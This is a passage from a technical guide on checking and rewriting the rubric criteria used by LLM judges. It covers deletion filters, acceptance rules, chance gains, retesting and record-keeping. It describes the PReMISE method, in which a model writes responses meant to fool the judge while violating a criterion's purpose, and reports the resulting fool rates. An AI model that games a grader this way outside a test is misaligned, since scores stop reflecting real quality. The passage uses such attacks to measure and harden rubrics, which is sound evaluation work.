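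The study did not test edits guided by an author, so it doesn't show that rewriting is useless. Its human labels combined several people's judgements by average or majority, so they didn't represent one author's intention. On HealthBench, the procedure edited only five criteria, which covered 15% of the evaluation cases, so even a good edit could hardly have changed the overall figure. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This approach suits an author who has an intent statement.

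Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same signal to delete criteria instead of rewriting them. If every judge agrees on $n_a$ of $n$ responses, a criterion's score is

$$\frac{n_a + 1}{n + 2}$$

and their strictest setting drops any criterion below 0.80. One on which three judges all agree for 30 of 40 responses scores 31/42, or 0.74, and goes. On a set of legal tasks with human labels, this raised agreement between the judges' majority and people from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

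That gain doesn't mean that any judge understood a criterion better, because the filter removes disputed criteria from the comparison. On the legal tasks, a criterion's score also correlated only weakly (0.127) with whether its verdicts matched people's. If every judge misread "when" in the same way, the emergency-care criterion would score highly and stay. If the judges disagreed, the filter might delete half the weight of the headache rubric. Deleting a criterion makes more sense when a benchmark has hundreds of interchangeable ones than when the author needs that particular criterion.

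### Deciding whether to accept a rewrite

A rewrite can address a real misunderstanding and still not help. Borowiec and Castle's revised rubric, for example, did not bring raters' ratings closer to the experts'. The criterion's author therefore needs a rule for when to reject a rewrite.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for edits that make a criterion harder to exploit. One model writes responses intended to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge scores them out of 10, and another model checks, without seeing the scores, whether each high-scoring response is a violation. The fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and are confirmed as violations. A repair model then proposes edits of fixed kinds, such as stating when the criterion applies, naming what earns no credit, or replacing an abstract term with something observable.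 An edited criterion can't exceed 150 words.

Let $F$ be the fool rate, $A$ the agreement among judges and $\delta$ the loss of agreement that the researchers will tolerate. They accept a revision $r'$ of criterion $r$ only if, on development data,

$$F(r') < F(r) \quad \text{and} \quad A(r') \ge A(r) - \delta$$

If no revision passes, the criterion stays unchanged. With $\delta$ at zero, the fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Alpha also fell in the final audit, from 0.531 to 0.519, even though the rule had allowed no drop in alpha on the development data. When the rule ignored agreement, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488. The fool rates depend on the checking model, and human annotators agreed with only 73% of the violations it flagged.

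Agreement among judges is a weak safeguard here too. Roy and colleagues also audited rubrics from other methods. Judges agreed much better on one set than on another (an alpha of 0.56 against 0.32), but the attacking model fooled them in 52% of attempts with the first and 30% with the second. An author who has labels can replace $A$ with agreement with those labels, and accept a rewrite only if all of these hold:

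- It matches the author better on held-out cases, and the comparison by question makes chance an unlikely explanation.
- The judge still gets right every decided case that the author marked beforehand as essential.
- Accuracy on minimal pairs does not fall, and repeat agreement falls by no more than an amount fixed in advance.
- Responses written to exploit the new wording succeed less often than responses written to exploit the old one.

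The author should write down the thresholds before seeing any results, since almost any outcome can look acceptable afterwards.

Testing many rewrites makes it easy to find one that looks better only by chance. Suppose ten rewrites each change 15 verdicts on the development cases, and each change is as likely to make a verdict wrong as to correct it. The net gain for one rewrite then averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. The best of ten independent results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best rewrite will seem to gain about six verdicts without being any better than the original. Dev and colleagues found that automatic prompt optimisation often overfitted its synthetic validation data in a similar way.

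The held-out cases guard against this only until the author uses them to revise the criterion. Changing "an emergency department" to "a hospital" would probably correct the judge's verdict on the response about the stiff neck, but the author would be fitting the wording to a case from the final test. That response now belongs with the development cases, and testing the next version requires new questions and labels. If those aren't available, the author can accept the current rewrite and record the flaw.

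Rewriting should also stop once the remaining mismatches are about as common as the author's own slips, which affected about 5.3% of labels in the earlier example. The rewritten criterion leaves nine mismatches in 100. If $d$ is the share of responses on which the judge really differs from the author,

$$0.09 = 0.053\,(1-d) + 0.947\,d, \qquad d \approx 0.04$$

so perhaps four of the nine are real. Relabelling the nine, mixed in with others, will help to show which. If two successive rewrites each spoil about as many verdicts as they correct, the wording is probably no longer the problem. The author should then try another judge, or take the criterion out of the automatic reward and have people check it.

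### When to test again

A passing result applies only to the judge, grading prompt and kind of response that were tested. The same examples and context helped GPT-4o judge word choice but hindered Llama. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, the SummEval edits made the two small judges from OpenAI and Google more consistent between identical runs, but made Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 less consistent. Roy and colleagues found that rubrics selected to match human preferences worked best with larger judges, while a smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, predicted preferences better with no rubric. A new judge therefore needs the whole set of tests, even if it is stronger than the old one.

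After any change to the grading prompt, the tester needs to rerun at least the minimal pairs and decided cases. This includes moving from separate calls to a single call, or adding a rule about "such as". Before adapting the criterion to a new subject, the author needs to write a new intent statement. For example, "a symptom that distinguishes a dangerous headache" makes no sense in a rubric for chest pain, and after replacing "headache" with "chest pain", the author would still have to decide which symptoms count. The policy's responses also change during training, so the tester repeats the check on successive checkpoints.

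Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. To catch this, the tester can keep 60 fixed cases and rerun them every week. If the judge normally repeats 96% of its verdicts on those cases, about two will change by chance each week. Seven or more will change by chance only about 1% of the time, so that many changes is a reason to run the full tests again.

None of this is possible without a record of the original check. Han and Kim set a good example by fixing their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation and listing every later change with its date and reason. For a single criterion, the record should contain:

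- the exact text of every version of the criterion, with the reason for each change
- the intent statement, its version and the decided cases
- the complete grading prompt, including whether the judge sees one criterion or all of them in each call
- the judge's exact version, its temperature and reasoning settings, and the dates of the runs
- every test case, with both of the author's labels, the second expert's label, and whether it was for development or held out
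- how many wordings the author tried, and how many times anyone used the held-out cases
- the restatements, rationales and probe answers, with the codes that two people gave them
- repeat agreement, and the verdicts on every case before and after the rewrite
- the thresholds for accepting a rewrite, and when the author set them
- every known flaw that the author decided to accept, such as the judge's rejection of "hospital", so that whoever monitors training knows to look for it
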